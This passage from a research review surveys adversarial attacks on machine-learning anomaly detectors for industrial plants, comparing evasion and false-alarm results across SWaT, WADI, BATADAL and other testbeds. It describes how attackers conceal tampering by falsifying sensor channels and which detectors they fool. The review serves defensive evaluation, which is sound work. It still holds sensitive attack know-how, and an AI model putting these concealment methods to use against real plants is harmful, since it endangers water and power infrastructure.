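| 12, sensors only | 24 of 34 | 23 | 2.87 |
| 26, sensors and actuators | 29 of 34 | 27 | 3.74 |

SWaT has 36 attacks, but two pairs ran back to back, so each pair counts here as one attack. Unpredictable sensor noise caused the three failures.

The number of channels an attacker had to falsify varied widely. With 26 channels monitored, ten of the hidden attacks required only one falsified channel, while another required 16. In the test with 12 sensors, attacks that had set off fewer than six of them required 1.4 falsified channels on average, and the others required 5.63. Physics seems to matter, since an attack that disturbs more of the plant is harder to hide. Defenders could therefore add independent measurements where an attack would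 otherwise show up on only one or two channels.

The detector had also learned something about how the channels relate to one another. Replayed readings had fooled all four detectors in Erba and Tippenhauer's main tests, but in this study, when the attacker could falsify only sensors, replay hid just two attacks because the genuine pump and valve states contradicted the old sensor readings. When the attacker could falsify actuators too, replay required changing an average of 10.26 channels, nearly three times as many as the optimised changes did. The study is unusually good evidence for brittleness because chosen changes got past a detector that could detect contradictions between channels.

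Zizzo and colleagues' result doesn't refute Kravchik and Shabtai's failed search on the same plant, because Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker had to send the same values to the controllers and the detector. Zizzo and colleagues' detector was also easier to attack in one respect, because it monitored only about half of SWaT's channels. They left out the chemical sensors, whose normal readings drifted between the training and test recordings. If the detector had monitored more channels, the attacker might have needed to falsify more of them.

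Supervised classifiers can miss attacks too. In *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025) simulated the chlorination of drinking water and trained classifiers on four channels, including the tank level and the voltage of a pump. They altered the test data with FGSM, using budgets from 5% to 30% of each channel's range, and with a saliency method, which changes only the inputs that most affect the output.

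One measure of the damage was AUC, the probability that a model gives a random attack sample a higher score than a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The neural network's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.74 under FGSM and to 0.72 under the saliency method. Logistic regression, a simpler model, fell from 0.76 to 0.42 under FGSM but only to 0.70 under the saliency method. FGSM reduced recall faster than accuracy, so missed attacks grew faster than false alarms. The saliency method had the opposite effect.

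These results probably exaggerate the danger to a working plant. A shift of 30% of a channel's range is large, four channels have few relations for an attacker to violate, and half of the records were attacks. The more useful finding for defenders is that the simplest model was the most fragile under FGSM, so choosing a simple model does not in itself protect against attacks.

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, applied the saliency method to SWaT's recorded attacks, again with full access to the model. They report that the altered samples significantly reduced detection (evasion). Their main figure is for a defence, in which classifiers trained on 112,480 altered samples reached 95% accuracy on the original attack recording. The altered samples were made from that recording, so the test data were not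 really new to the classifiers. About 88% of the recording is normal, so a model that never raised an alarm would be about 88% accurate.

### Raising false alarms

Jia and colleagues tried to cause both false alarms and missed attacks by changing normal samples to look abnormal and attack samples to look normal. Their detectors were recurrent networks with a CUSUM rule, one covering all six stages of SWaT and one for WADI. The attacker was an insider who knew the network fully and could alter data on the way to the controllers.

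| Changes allowed | SWaT accuracy | SWaT precision / recall | WADI accuracy | WADI precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.40% | 0.96 / 0.86 | 71.36% | 0.62 / 0.70 |
| Sensors by 1% | 52.38% | 0.62 / 0.53 | 52.85% | 0.43 / 0.65 |
| Sensors by 10% | 48.78% | 0.65 / 0.58 | 49.88% | 0.42 / 0.67 |
| Sensors by 1%, plus actuators | 51.85% | 0.52 / 0.50 | 33.28% | 0.34 / 0.96 |
| Sensors by 10%, plus actuators | 28.84% | 0.12 / 0.84 | 32.23% | 0.33 / 0.95 |

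Changing the sensor readings by only 1% caused much of the drop in detector performance. On SWaT, this change cut both recall and precision by about a third, so it caused both evasion and false alarms.

On WADI, the effect was almost entirely an increase in false alarms. Judging from the study's figures, the detector flagged about 28% of normal samples before any changes, about 55% after the 1% changes to sensors, and nearly all of them once the actuators changed too. Recall hardly fell when only the sensors changed, and it rose when the actuators changed as well. But the WADI detector was already weak. The study labelled about 39% of the samples anomalous, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been about 61% accurate, not far below the original 71%.

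The largest changes also seem to have caused many false alarms in SWaT's detector, with only about one alarm in eight being correct. But the SWaT rows are hard to compare, because their figures imply that about 60% of samples were anomalous before the changes and about 11% after the largest ones. This may be partly because Jia and colleagues relabelled the data after each change, since an altered reading can itself enter or leave the acceptable range. The fall in accuracy is too large to dismiss, but the SWaT recall figures don't reliably show how much evasion took place.

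Tariq and colleagues found the same tendency towards false alarms in more general time-series detectors. They scaled each channel to a standard deviation of 1 and set ε to 0.1, so no reading moved by more than a tenth of its channel's standard deviation. None of the data came from an industrial plant. The table gives F1 scores for MSCRED (an autoencoder) and MTAD-GAT (a graph model that uses both forecasting and reconstruction errors).

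| Detector | Data | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCRED | Synthetic | 0.890 | 0.493 | 0.492 |
| MTAD-GAT | Mars rover | 0.950 | 0.719 | 0.687 |
| MTAD-GAT | Satellite | 0.894 | 0.804 | 0.775 |
| MTAD-GAT | Computer servers | 0.999 | 0.803 | 0.665 |

PGD did more harm than FGSM in every row, and the gap was large on the server data. A defender who tests only with FGSM may therefore overestimate a detector's robustness.

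In the server tests, the attacks caused alarm flooding. The rover results are unclear because the paper's main text describes many false alarms, while its appendix describes more missed anomalies. The MSCRED results are also inconsistent. Tariq and colleagues write that MSCRED flagged everything under attack, but they report a recall of 0.50, and flagging everything would give a recall of 1.

A third detector, CLMPPCA, was in use for a South Korean satellite. PGD raised its average prediction error in one subsystem from 0.081 to 3.391, and both methods kept its score constantly above the threshold, which was again alarm flooding. After the researchers reported the weakness, CLMPPCA's creators reproduced it on the deployed system. When the paper was written, that system was offline, and the creators and other developers at the Korean Aerospace Research Institute were looking for a defence.

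A test's result can also depend on how it limits the attacker's changes. FGSM and PGD severely degraded MSCRED's performance when the limit applied to the largest change in any single reading, as in the table. When Tariq and colleagues instead limited the combined size of all the changes (the square root of their summed squares), neither method had much effect. A claim of robustness should therefore state the type of limit as well as its size.

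### Wrong diagnoses

Some models also name the fault, so they can fail in a third way, by correctly raising an alarm but naming the wrong fault. Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, tested three neural networks of this kind on the fault version of the Tennessee Eastman process and found them strongly vulnerable to adversarial inputs. They used six attack methods, four of them white-box, including FGSM and PGD, and limited how far the attacks could change any single value.

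One of the six methods was noise that moved every value up or down at random by the full ε. FGSM moves values by the same amount, so comparing the two isolates the effect of choosing the signs. Defenders could use the same control, because without it they can't easily tell whether a model is vulnerable to an attacker or just sensitive to noise. They should also count missed faults, false alarms and wrong diagnoses separately, because overall accuracy combines all three.

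### Fooling two detectors at once

Real plants seldom rely on a learned detector alone. Jia and colleagues repeated their SWaT test with added rule checkers that compared the states of 20 actuators with the readings of 11 sensors. The attacker could not see the rules and learned only whether an input passed. At first the rule checkers caught 88.12% of the altered inputs, and accuracy recovered to 86.11%.

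The researchers then adapted the inputs until the rule checkers raised no alarms. On these inputs, the learned detector's accuracy fell from 89.40% to 39.56%. Most of the errors were again false alarms, with a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 0.76. This result comes from one plant, because WADI had no rule checkers. The team did not test whether the altered data could help an attacker damage the plant. Training models to recognise the altered inputs had mixed results in a follow-up experiment. Constant alarms from a learned detector while every rule holds could be a sign of tampering.

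*CITADEL* (2026) reports a better outcome for the defence, though for radio signals instead of plant readings. Its system detects jamming in industrial wireless networks using a classifier and an autoencoder, and an attack has to evade both to go unnoticed. The researchers gave the attacker full access and used FGSM and PGD against each part and against the whole system. The attacks failed to evade both parts at once, even after 200 PGD steps with an ε of 0.10. The researchers attribute this to conflicting gradients, meaning that changes that helped against one part tended to work against the other.

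The rule checkers on SWaT also looked strong until the researchers adapted their attack. The attacker in *CITADEL* had already optimised against both parts, so the attack's failure there is more convincing than the rule checkers' early success. For plant detectors, this suggests choosing a second detector that responds differently from the first to a change in the readings, then testing the pair against an attacker who knows about both.

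## How much an opponent must know and control

The two views differ first in how capable an opponent they assume. Kravchik and Shabtai searched for attacks on SWaT and failed, while Zizzo and colleagues succeeded. The two studies let the opponent alter different data, but both assumed an opponent who knew the detector completely, as few real intruders would. Brittleness is a much more serious problem if the attacks still work for an opponent who knows little and controls only a few channels.

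### The scale of assumptions

Studies that give the opponent white-box access assume the most knowledge, while others assume only partial knowledge. In *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025), for example, the opponent knows only the detector's graph, meaning which channels the detector treats as related. Erba and Tippenhauer assumed the least, with an opponent who knew neither the detector nor the physics of the plant.

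An opponent may also need to know how the detector preprocesses its data. Before scoring readings, many detectors cut them into overlapping windows, smooth them, or replace each window with summary figures such as its mean and maximum. An opponent who assumes the wrong window length may calculate changes that affect the real detector quite differently than intended.

Some opponents can also query the detector by submitting readings and learning whether they raise an alarm. *FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, 2026) hides the model and its preprocessing from the opponent but allows queries. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) rules out queries for its black-box opponent because probing a live detector might raise an alarm. An opponent who can't query may still train a substitute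 model on similar data and hope that inputs that fool the substitute also fool the real detector.

Opponents differ in how many channels they control. An intruder at a remote pumping station may be able to alter only the few sensors there, while one in the SCADA system may be able to alter every channel. An opponent can also manipulate timing instead of values. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), the opponent changes only the arrival times of network reports.

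| Study | Knows the model | Knows the preprocessing | Can query | Channels altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and colleagues | Fully | Fully | Not needed | On average 2.87 of 12, or 3.74 of 26 |
| Erba and colleagues, full access | Fully | Fully | Yes | From two to all |
| Erba and colleagues, black-box | Only the general type | No | No | From two to all |
| Erba and Tippenhauer | No | No | No | Some or all |
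| Ghosh and colleagues | No | Estimates the window length | Yes | Sensors only |

### Hiding anomalies in two water networks

Erba and colleagues varied the opponent's knowledge and control separately. They trained their main detector, an autoencoder, once on the BATADAL dataset and once on the WADI dataset. They simulated the BATADAL attacks again because the original recording already contained some false readings meant to hide the attacks. The opponent could alter data on its way from the PLCs to the SCADA system, so the controllers still received the true values.

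The opponent with full access searched for readings that the detector would accept. The black-box opponent knew only that the detector worked by reconstruction, so it recorded normal traffic, trained a separate model of normal behaviour and used it to make abnormal readings look normal. For comparison, the researchers also tested a simple replay of old normal readings. The table gives the detector's recall, which was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI without any concealment.

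| Channels altered | BATADAL: replay | BATADAL: full access | BATADAL: black-box | WADI: replay | WADI: full access | WADI: black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (43 or 82) | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
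| Those of one PLC | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

In the best-known result, an opponent cut recall on WADI from 0.68 to 0.12 by altering only four of 82 channels. But this opponent had full access, and the researchers chose the four channels in hindsight, separately for each attack, to suit the opponent. With an equally favourable choice of channels, the black-box opponent reduced recall to 0.27.

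It is more realistic to assume that the opponent controls everything connected to one PLC, because a real intruder might break into a single substation. With this control, the black-box opponent reduced recall to 0.34 on BATADAL and 0.36 on WADI. When the opponent could read only that PLC's channels as well, recall fell less, to 0.39 and 0.45, but this is still a large loss given that the opponent knows almost nothing about the detector.

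The replay results partly support the physical argument. On BATADAL, replaying all 43 channels hid every anomaly, but replaying only 20 raised recall to 0.93, from 0.60 without concealment, because the old readings contradicted the genuine ones. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay makes attacks easier to detect unless the opponent controls at least 95% of the channels.

Their figures include exceptions, however. On WADI, replaying ten or fewer channels lowered recall, sometimes slightly and sometimes substantially. On BATADAL, replaying one PLC's channels lowered it to 0.36. This may be because one PLC's channels mostly depend on one another, so replaying them together creates few contradictions. A defender therefore can't judge safety only by how many channels an intruder could reach, because which channels they are also matters.

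Full access to the detector helped the opponent less on BATADAL than on WADI. When the opponent controlled every BATADAL channel, recall was 0.14 with either full or black-box access. With 20 channels, recall was 0.22 with full access and 0.38 with black-box access, and with two channels the difference almost disappeared. The black-box opponent also didn't need a long recording. With 5% of the normal data, this opponent reduced BATADAL recall to 0.22 on average. For WADI, where 5% is about 16 hours, the paper reports 0.24 in one place and 0.50 in another.

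These recall figures count time steps, not attacks. WADI's attacks last about eleven minutes on average, so a recall of 0.12 would leave about 80 seconds of alarm per attack if the alarms were evenly spread, which might be enough for an attentive operator. In a live trial on the WADI testbed, though, the researchers repeated five of the recorded manipulations, and the detector caught four without concealment but none when the opponent controlled all channels, with or without full access. The researchers manipulated the real actuators but simulated the rewriting of the sensor values.

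### Carrying over to other networks

Erba and colleagues also tried the black-box method on two other BATADAL detectors. Altering every channel reduced recall from 0.63 to 0.12 for an LSTM network and from 0.67 to 0.18 for a convolutional network. Altering ten channels reduced recall to 0.29 for the LSTM and 0.38 for the convolutional network.

This differs a little from the usual transfer of adversarial examples, because the opponent had not made the false readings to fool any particular detector. The readings resembled normal operation, which all three detectors accept. The result probably reflects what the detectors have in common more than it reflects their networks. All three detectors learned from the same data and score reconstruction error, so adding a second detector of this kind would probably do little to make a plant safer.

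### Channels against checks

The number of channels an opponent must control depends on how many independent relations the detector checks. If a detector checks only that a tank's level changes by inflow minus outflow, an opponent who controls both flow readings can raise them by the same amount without violating the check. A second flow meter upstream would add a check that detects this change. More generally, if a detector makes r independent checks and the opponent can adjust m quantities, where m is larger than r, at least m − r independent combinations of small changes leave every check unaffected.

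*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) measured such blind spots on recordings from a hydraulic test rig with 17 channels. The opponent had full access and could rescale and shift the readings of one to four channels. The aim was to make another model, which judged the condition of parts such as the pump and the cooler, report them as healthier than they were, rather than to hide an existing attack. The detector used PCA to find combinations of readings that barely vary in normal operation, which are in effect learned invariants.

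With eight such combinations, the detector caught 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel. But the researchers also examined cases that each paired a group of channels with a judgement to falsify. In 64.7% of these cases, some very small change would shift the judgement without affecting the detector. With four combinations or fewer, this was true in at least 98.9% of cases. With all 85, the detector had no blind spots, so adding independent checks helps.

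The 64.7% figure overstates the practical danger because it describes changes too small to do much harm. When the researchers searched for larger changes in 680 cases, they found 94 in which the changes produced a falsely reassuring judgement without raising an alarm. They also tested GDN and the transformer-based detector TranAD. Neither had an exact blind spot, but both had channel groups that an opponent could exploit.

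Chebolu and colleagues then tested attacks built with substitute models instead of full access to the detector. These attacks were often weaker, but they rarely lost most of their effect. With full access, the typical harm, measured as the shift in the detector's judgement, was 0.155. With substitutes of the same design, it ranged from 0.058 to 0.156, depending partly on how much training data the opponent had. With a substitute of a different design, it was 0.089.

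### Fourteen detectors tested from the outside

The broadest black-box comparison is FEVA-ICS, which Ghosh and colleagues presented in June 2026. It covers 14 detectors, ten trained on SWaT and four on BATADAL. At least half are supervised classifiers, such as decision trees, and the rest include autoencoders and other detectors of unusual data. The opponent could alter sensor readings but not actuators, and had to keep each reading within its valid range and free of unrealistic jumps.

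The researchers compared two attacks. In one, the opponent queried the detector and adjusted the readings based on its outputs, with changes of about 1% of a channel's range. In the other, the opponent trained a substitute model and applied FGSM and PGD to it. The query-based attack usually did more damage. The table gives the results of the query-based attack for six detectors.

| Detector | Data | Accuracy before | Precision / recall before | Accuracy after | Precision / recall after |
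|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | SWaT | 0.985 | 0.90 / 0.98 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Convolutional network | SWaT | 0.997 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| LSTM autoencoder | SWaT | 0.816 | 0.58 / 0.80 | 0 | 0 / 0.0001 |
| Support vector machine | SWaT | 0.960 | 0.82 / 0.85 | 0.121 | 0.12 / 1 |
| Neural network with smoothed input | SWaT | 0.978 | 0.96 / 0.85 | 0.674 | 0.27 / 0.98 |
| Nearest neighbours | BATADAL | 0.780 | 0.25 / 0.55 | 0.038 | 0.04 / 0.37 |

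Ghosh and colleagues misread the support vector machine's results when they write that it and the neural network with smoothed input kept some robustness. The support vector machine's recall is exactly 1, and its precision and accuracy are both 0.1214, almost exactly the share of attack samples in the SWaT data (54,584 of 449,920). A detector gets those three numbers by raising an alarm at every moment. The opponent hid no attacks but achieved complete alarm flooding, and an operator would soon switch such a detector off.

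The neural network did better, but it too caught nearly every attack partly because it raised many more alarms. Its scores imply that it flagged about 0.5% of normal samples before the test and about 37% during it. At one sample a second, false alarms would rise from about 20 seconds an hour to about 22 minutes an hour.

Five of the 14 detectors ended with an accuracy of zero, meaning they flagged every normal sample and missed every attack. The test altered each stretch of data in whichever direction would make the detector wrong, but no single opponent would want both false alarms and missed attacks at once. The zeros therefore measure how many of a detector's answers small changes can reverse, and don't show what a single attack would do.

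These results are also more extreme than those of most tests with full access. Jia and colleagues' opponent knew the detector fully and changed SWaT's sensor readings by 1%, but the detector was still right about half the time. An opponent with full access can do anything that one limited to queries can, so the difference must come from the detectors, the search method or the scoring. Until another group repeats the test, the ranking of methods is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

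Some of the detectors had little performance to lose because they already did poorly on unaltered data. None of the four BATADAL detectors exceeded 78% accuracy on that data, whereas a detector that never raised an alarm would have reached about 90%.

The tests also only partly answer the physical argument. Ghosh and colleagues approximated the plant's physics with correlations in the data instead of modelling it, so some of the altered readings may have broken invariants that a simple rule checker would catch. Most of Jia and colleagues' altered inputs broke such invariants at first.

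### What a substitute model reveals

The substitutes imitated most of the detectors closely. They gave the same answer on at least 98% of samples for nine of the ten SWaT detectors, and on 76% to 90% of samples for the four BATADAL detectors. High agreement is weaker evidence of close imitation when most samples are normal, because a model that never raised an alarm would agree with the SWaT random forest about 87% of the time.

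Attacks built on the substitute model did less harm to the random forest than query-based attacks did. FGSM reduced its accuracy from 0.985 to 0.448 and PGD to 0.676, while recall stayed at about 0.71 in both cases. Most of the damage came from false alarms, with the detector flagging about 59% of normal samples under FGSM and about 33% under PGD. The test made this outcome more likely because it allowed far larger changes to normal samples than to attack samples.

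PGD did more harm than FGSM in Tariq and colleagues' full-access tests, but it did less here, where the attacks were built on a substitute model. PGD's extra steps probably fit the changes to quirks of the substitute that the real detector doesn't share. Defenders who run a black-box test should therefore include FGSM as well as PGD.

Ghosh and colleagues also measured transfer rates for four pairs of detectors. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial inputs made for one detector that also succeed against the other.

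| Data | Made for | Tested on | FGSM | Query-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Deep neural network | Random forest | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| SWaT | Decision tree | Convolutional network | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| BATADAL | Nearest neighbours | Decision tree | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| BATADAL | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low rate in the second row to how the two detectors handle time. The decision tree uses windows of several readings and the convolutional network uses single moments, so changes made to fool one may not work on the other. They conclude that mixing such designs could limit the transfer of attacks.

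But the unrounded rate is 0.1214 for both methods, again the share of attack samples in SWaT. The network would have exactly this error rate if it missed every attack and raised no false alarms. Ordinary mistakes can't account for the figure, because the network classified 99.7% of the unaltered samples correctly. The lowest transfer rate in the table may well describe complete evasion, though this is a guess because the paper doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms. The rate is therefore weak support for the idea that differences in preprocessing protect a detector.

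Other evidence suggests that transferred attacks are often milder. *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* (Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2025) tested adversarial inputs made with one substitute network on six detectors, using records from electric-vehicle charging and sensor readings from a simulated clean room. The opponent didn't know the detectors but had their training and test data, which is a generous assumption.

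On the charging data, PGD with an ε of 0.11 reduced the recall of CatBoost, a model built from many decision trees, from 0.921 to 0.836. Recall fell to about 0.51 only at an ε of 0.91, about three times the level at which the researchers say changes usually stop being stealthy. A neural network lost less recall than CatBoost, even though the substitute was also a neural network.

A low transfer rate from one substitute still doesn't prove that a detector is robust. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that two attacks succeeded only 7% and 20% of the time on average across substitutes. But different substitutes fooled the detectors on different inputs, and for nearly every input at least one substitute worked. Plant detectors may behave differently, but a defender who wants to rule out transfer should test with several substitutes and report the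 worst result as well as the average.

### Whether an opponent could query a live detector

The most damaging black-box results depend on queries, so their practical relevance depends on whether an intruder could make them. Erba and colleagues' objection is strong for evasion, because the opponent wants to stay hidden and a failed query raises an alarm. Ghosh and colleagues reply in part that the opponent might learn the detector's behaviour by passively watching which readings raise alerts. That would attract less attention, but the opponent could not choose the readings and would need to see the alerts, which normally appear on the operators' screens.

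An opponent also has only one attempt at each minute of live data, because the detector scores it once. A researcher testing on recorded data can submit many versions of the same minute and keep the one that works best. An opponent with a private copy of the detector could avoid this problem, but would already be close to having full access.

The objection is weaker for alarm flooding. An opponent who wants false alarms doesn't mind if a query raises one, although the first few might lead operators to the intrusion. Many of the black-box tests produced mainly false alarms, so defenders shouldn't dismiss query-based attacks altogether. They can restrict who sees alarms and scores, and treat a run of brief, unexplained alarms as possible probing.

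An attacker who trains a substitute model does not have to query the detector, but does need data. In *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Murillo and colleagues (2024) examined whether an intruder could carry out nine published approaches. Two of them train a substitute on recordings of the plant under attack. To collect these, the intruder would have to attack the plant first, and the detector would probably notice. Ghosh and colleagues' substitutes have the same problem, because they learned from labelled data like the detector's own. Researchers can download labelled attacks on SWaT, but an intruder would seldom find such data at a working plant.

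The review also criticises Jia and colleagues and Zizzo and colleagues for assuming that an opponent can alter a series of readings to prepare for a later one. An intruder would have to know the later reading in advance or change values that the historian had already stored. Zizzo and colleagues gave their opponent this knowledge through an accurate model of the plant, which would be hard to obtain for abnormal conditions. *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2024) removed the assumption by letting the opponent change only the latest readings. According to the review, the attacks still evaded several detectors, though the opponent had full access.

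Erba, Murillo and colleagues expected no particular obstacle to four of the nine approaches. One was ordinary replay, and the other three came from Erba's own earlier work, so an outside assessment would be useful. Two of those three have versions that require only normal traffic and the ability to alter some channels, without queries or recordings of attacks. Keeping the detector's design secret would do little to stop an opponent using these versions, but authenticating the sensor signals would do more. Erba and colleagues accept that full authentication would eventually prevent this kind of attack on the plant's network, though it would hinder normal operation. Authentication would not help if the intruder had broken into the computer that runs the detector.

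## Whether the tests reflect what can happen in a real plant

Researchers test most attacks on learned detectors by altering recorded data, where they can set any channel to any value. Critics object that no real plant could produce some of the altered readings, and that other changes are so large that no attack remains to detect. They also object that the scores can mislead even when the altered data are realistic.

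### Readings that no plant could produce

FGSM and PGD change every value by up to a set limit, and neither method prevents a tank's reported level from rising while its flow readings imply that it should fall. Simple rule checkers at first caught most of the inputs that Jia and colleagues altered, so a test without such rules can exaggerate the danger.

Tests can be made more realistic by allowing only changes to sensor readings that the plant's physics permits. *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Blakely, 2026) describes a plan for such an evaluation, using 134 days of data recorded every 30 seconds at an operating facility. Ten constraints, including temperature limits, an energy balance and a maximum rate of change for each sensor, would define what is physically possible.

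The plan was to test each of eight detectors on artificial disturbances in four tiers of severity. Four of the detectors were a forecasting network, an autoencoder, a detector of abrupt changes and a detector of broken correlations between channels. The other four learn a network of causal or probabilistic links between channels.

| Tier | Size of the changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Within the variation already observed |
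| 2 | Beyond the plant's history, but within its physical limits |
| 3 | Close to the physical limits |
| 4 | Beyond the physical limits |

Tier 4 checks the test itself, since any useful detector should flag impossible readings. Blakely also planned to score each detector twice, once with the limits on, so that the software would clip every change to what the constraints allow, and once with them off. A detector that did well only with the limits off would be reacting to impossible values, which a careful attacker would avoid.

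Blakely hypothesized that the main detectors would miss changes that look acceptable at every moment but add up to something significant, because each detector examines the data at one time scale and in one way. The slides contain the hypothesis and the plan but no results. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025) describes a similar evaluation at Argonne with four types of detector and five tiers.

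In October, Blakely (2026) reported results from a 143-channel test loop for liquid sodium in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*. Blakely tested the eight planned detectors and three simpler ones, including PCA, against nine kinds of disturbance, and repeated seven of them on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process. Each detector could flag at most 0.1% of normal samples, which allows up to about three false alarms a day at one decision every 30 seconds. The April plan had used limits of 1% and 5%, which would allow about 29 and 144 a day.

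The table shows the share of disturbed samples that the best detector in each family flagged at tier 2, with the limits on. The classical family includes the three simpler detectors and the detector of abrupt changes, and the neural family includes the autoencoder and the forecasting network.

| Disturbance | Plant: classical | Plant: neural | Simulator: classical | Simulator: neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
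| Artificial oscillation | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Imitated operator changes | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Related channels moved together | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Growing noise | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Replay of old readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Drift with gaps | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The hypothesis was partly right. The detector of abrupt changes compares consecutive samples, so it could not detect a constant offset, which leaves the differences between samples unchanged. On the disturbance that moved related channels together by a fixed amount, its AUC at the plant was 0.500, no better than guessing. But at least one of the three detectors added after April detected that disturbance completely. Defenders who want a small set of detectors should therefore choose ones that measure different quantities,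 such as levels and rates of change.

The neural detectors did much worse at the plant than on the simulator, so the simulator results alone would have badly misled a buyer. The comparison can't show that simulation itself caused the drop, because the two processes also differ. Simple methods outperformed the neural detectors at this plant, but it was in a steady state in 96.4% of the record's segments. Blakely expects the ranking to reverse at plants that often start up, shut down or change products.

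Turning the limits off changed no detector's average AUC by more than 0.010. This suggests that the detectors were not relying on impossible values, but the evidence is weak. Clipping to the limits had altered only 16.1% of the disturbed rows at tier 4, 4.9% at tier 3 and none below that. Also, with five runs per setting, the statistical test could not have reached the 5% significance level whatever the data showed.

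Blakely also tried a plain limit alarm, which sounds when a sensor reading leaves its allowed range. It raised no false alarms, but its median detection rate across the disturbances was zero up to tier 3 and about 11% at tier 4.

The October results only partly address the physical objection. The limits apply to each channel separately and come mostly from that channel's own history, and Blakely notes that a change within them may still be physically impossible. The April plan also included constraints that link channels, such as the energy balance, which better reflect what a plant can do. Blakely wrote the changes into recorded data, so the controllers never reacted to them, and it is unclear whether this made the disturbances easier or harder to detect. None of the disturbances targeted a particular detector, so the results cover plausible tampering but not the worst case.

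### Physically possible and still effective

*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* tests changes that are both physically possible and chosen to fool the detector. The researchers simulated a power grid with 14 nodes and trained a random forest on labelled normal and attacked data. The attacker knew the grid's layout and could see the detector's estimated probability of an attack. The attacker shifted the grid's state by a limited amount instead of editing readings one by one, and the simulation recalculated every reading from the shifted state.

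The detector's macro-F1 (the unweighted average of the F1 for each class) fell from 0.97 to 0.33. In a variant where some power lines had no meters, it caught only 26% of the attacked samples. The laws of physics did not prevent this because they allow a power grid to be in many different states, and false readings that all describe one of those states are consistent with one another. A consistency check can therefore show only that the readings are physically possible, not that they are true.

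The constraint did hinder the attacker, though. Attackers with partial knowledge of the layout were the easiest to catch because their changes were large and inconsistent. The researchers also designed attacks using a simplified, linear model of the grid and tested them on a more realistic one. These attacks got past the standard check for bad data only when the attacker knew between half and all of the layout. Defenders therefore have a reason to treat network diagrams and plant models as sensitive.

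Ordinary attacks do not always break physical rules either. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit in which invariants mined from SWaT's data flagged only 13 to 16 of its 36 attacks. Requiring every change to satisfy the known invariants may therefore still leave an attacker many options. According to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), recent studies have used physics to make attacks more coherent, but nobody has measured how much a strict conservation law reduces those options.

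### Changes that undo the attack

In *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues (2022) argue that the usual measures of robustness go wrong in industrial settings. In an example like theirs, an attacker closes a valve to cut off a district's water, then alters the attack to evade the detector. If the alteration goes so far that the valve opens again, the detector is right to report normal operation.

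The simplest of those measures is empirical robustness (ER), the average size of a successful change relative to the size of the original input:

ER = (1/N) · Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ / ‖xᵢ‖

Here xᵢ is an original sample, x′ᵢ is its altered version, and N is the number of alterations that changed the model's answer. If the original is (3, 4) and the altered version is (3, 1), the change has length 3 and the original has length 5, so the ratio is 0.6. A higher ER means the attack needed larger changes.

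The standard version counts any change in the model's output. But a model that mistakes one kind of attack for another still raises an alarm, and a model that labels a harmless sample as normal has made no error. Two other common measures, local loss sensitivity and CLEVER, have the same flaw. They also need gradients, so they do not work for decision trees.

Perales Gómez and colleagues train extra classifiers, called support models, to separate normal from abnormal data. They then alter abnormal samples until the detector classifies them as normal. If most support models also classify an altered sample as normal, the researchers assume it has become harmless and discard it. They calculate ER from the remaining samples.

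The researchers tested this on the fault version of the Tennessee Eastman process, with white-box access and two detectors trained on labelled faults. The support models were a random forest and boosted decision trees, and the researchers discarded a sample only if both agreed. The attack stopped changing each sample as soon as the detector accepted it, which kept the changes small.

| | Convolutional network | LSTM network |
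|---|---|---|
| Altered samples accepted as normal | 3,007,479 | 2,652,192 |
| Share discarded as harmless | 15% | 10% |
| Samples that still looked abnormal | 2,545,456 | 2,382,082 |
| Median ER of those samples | 1.110 | 0.601 |

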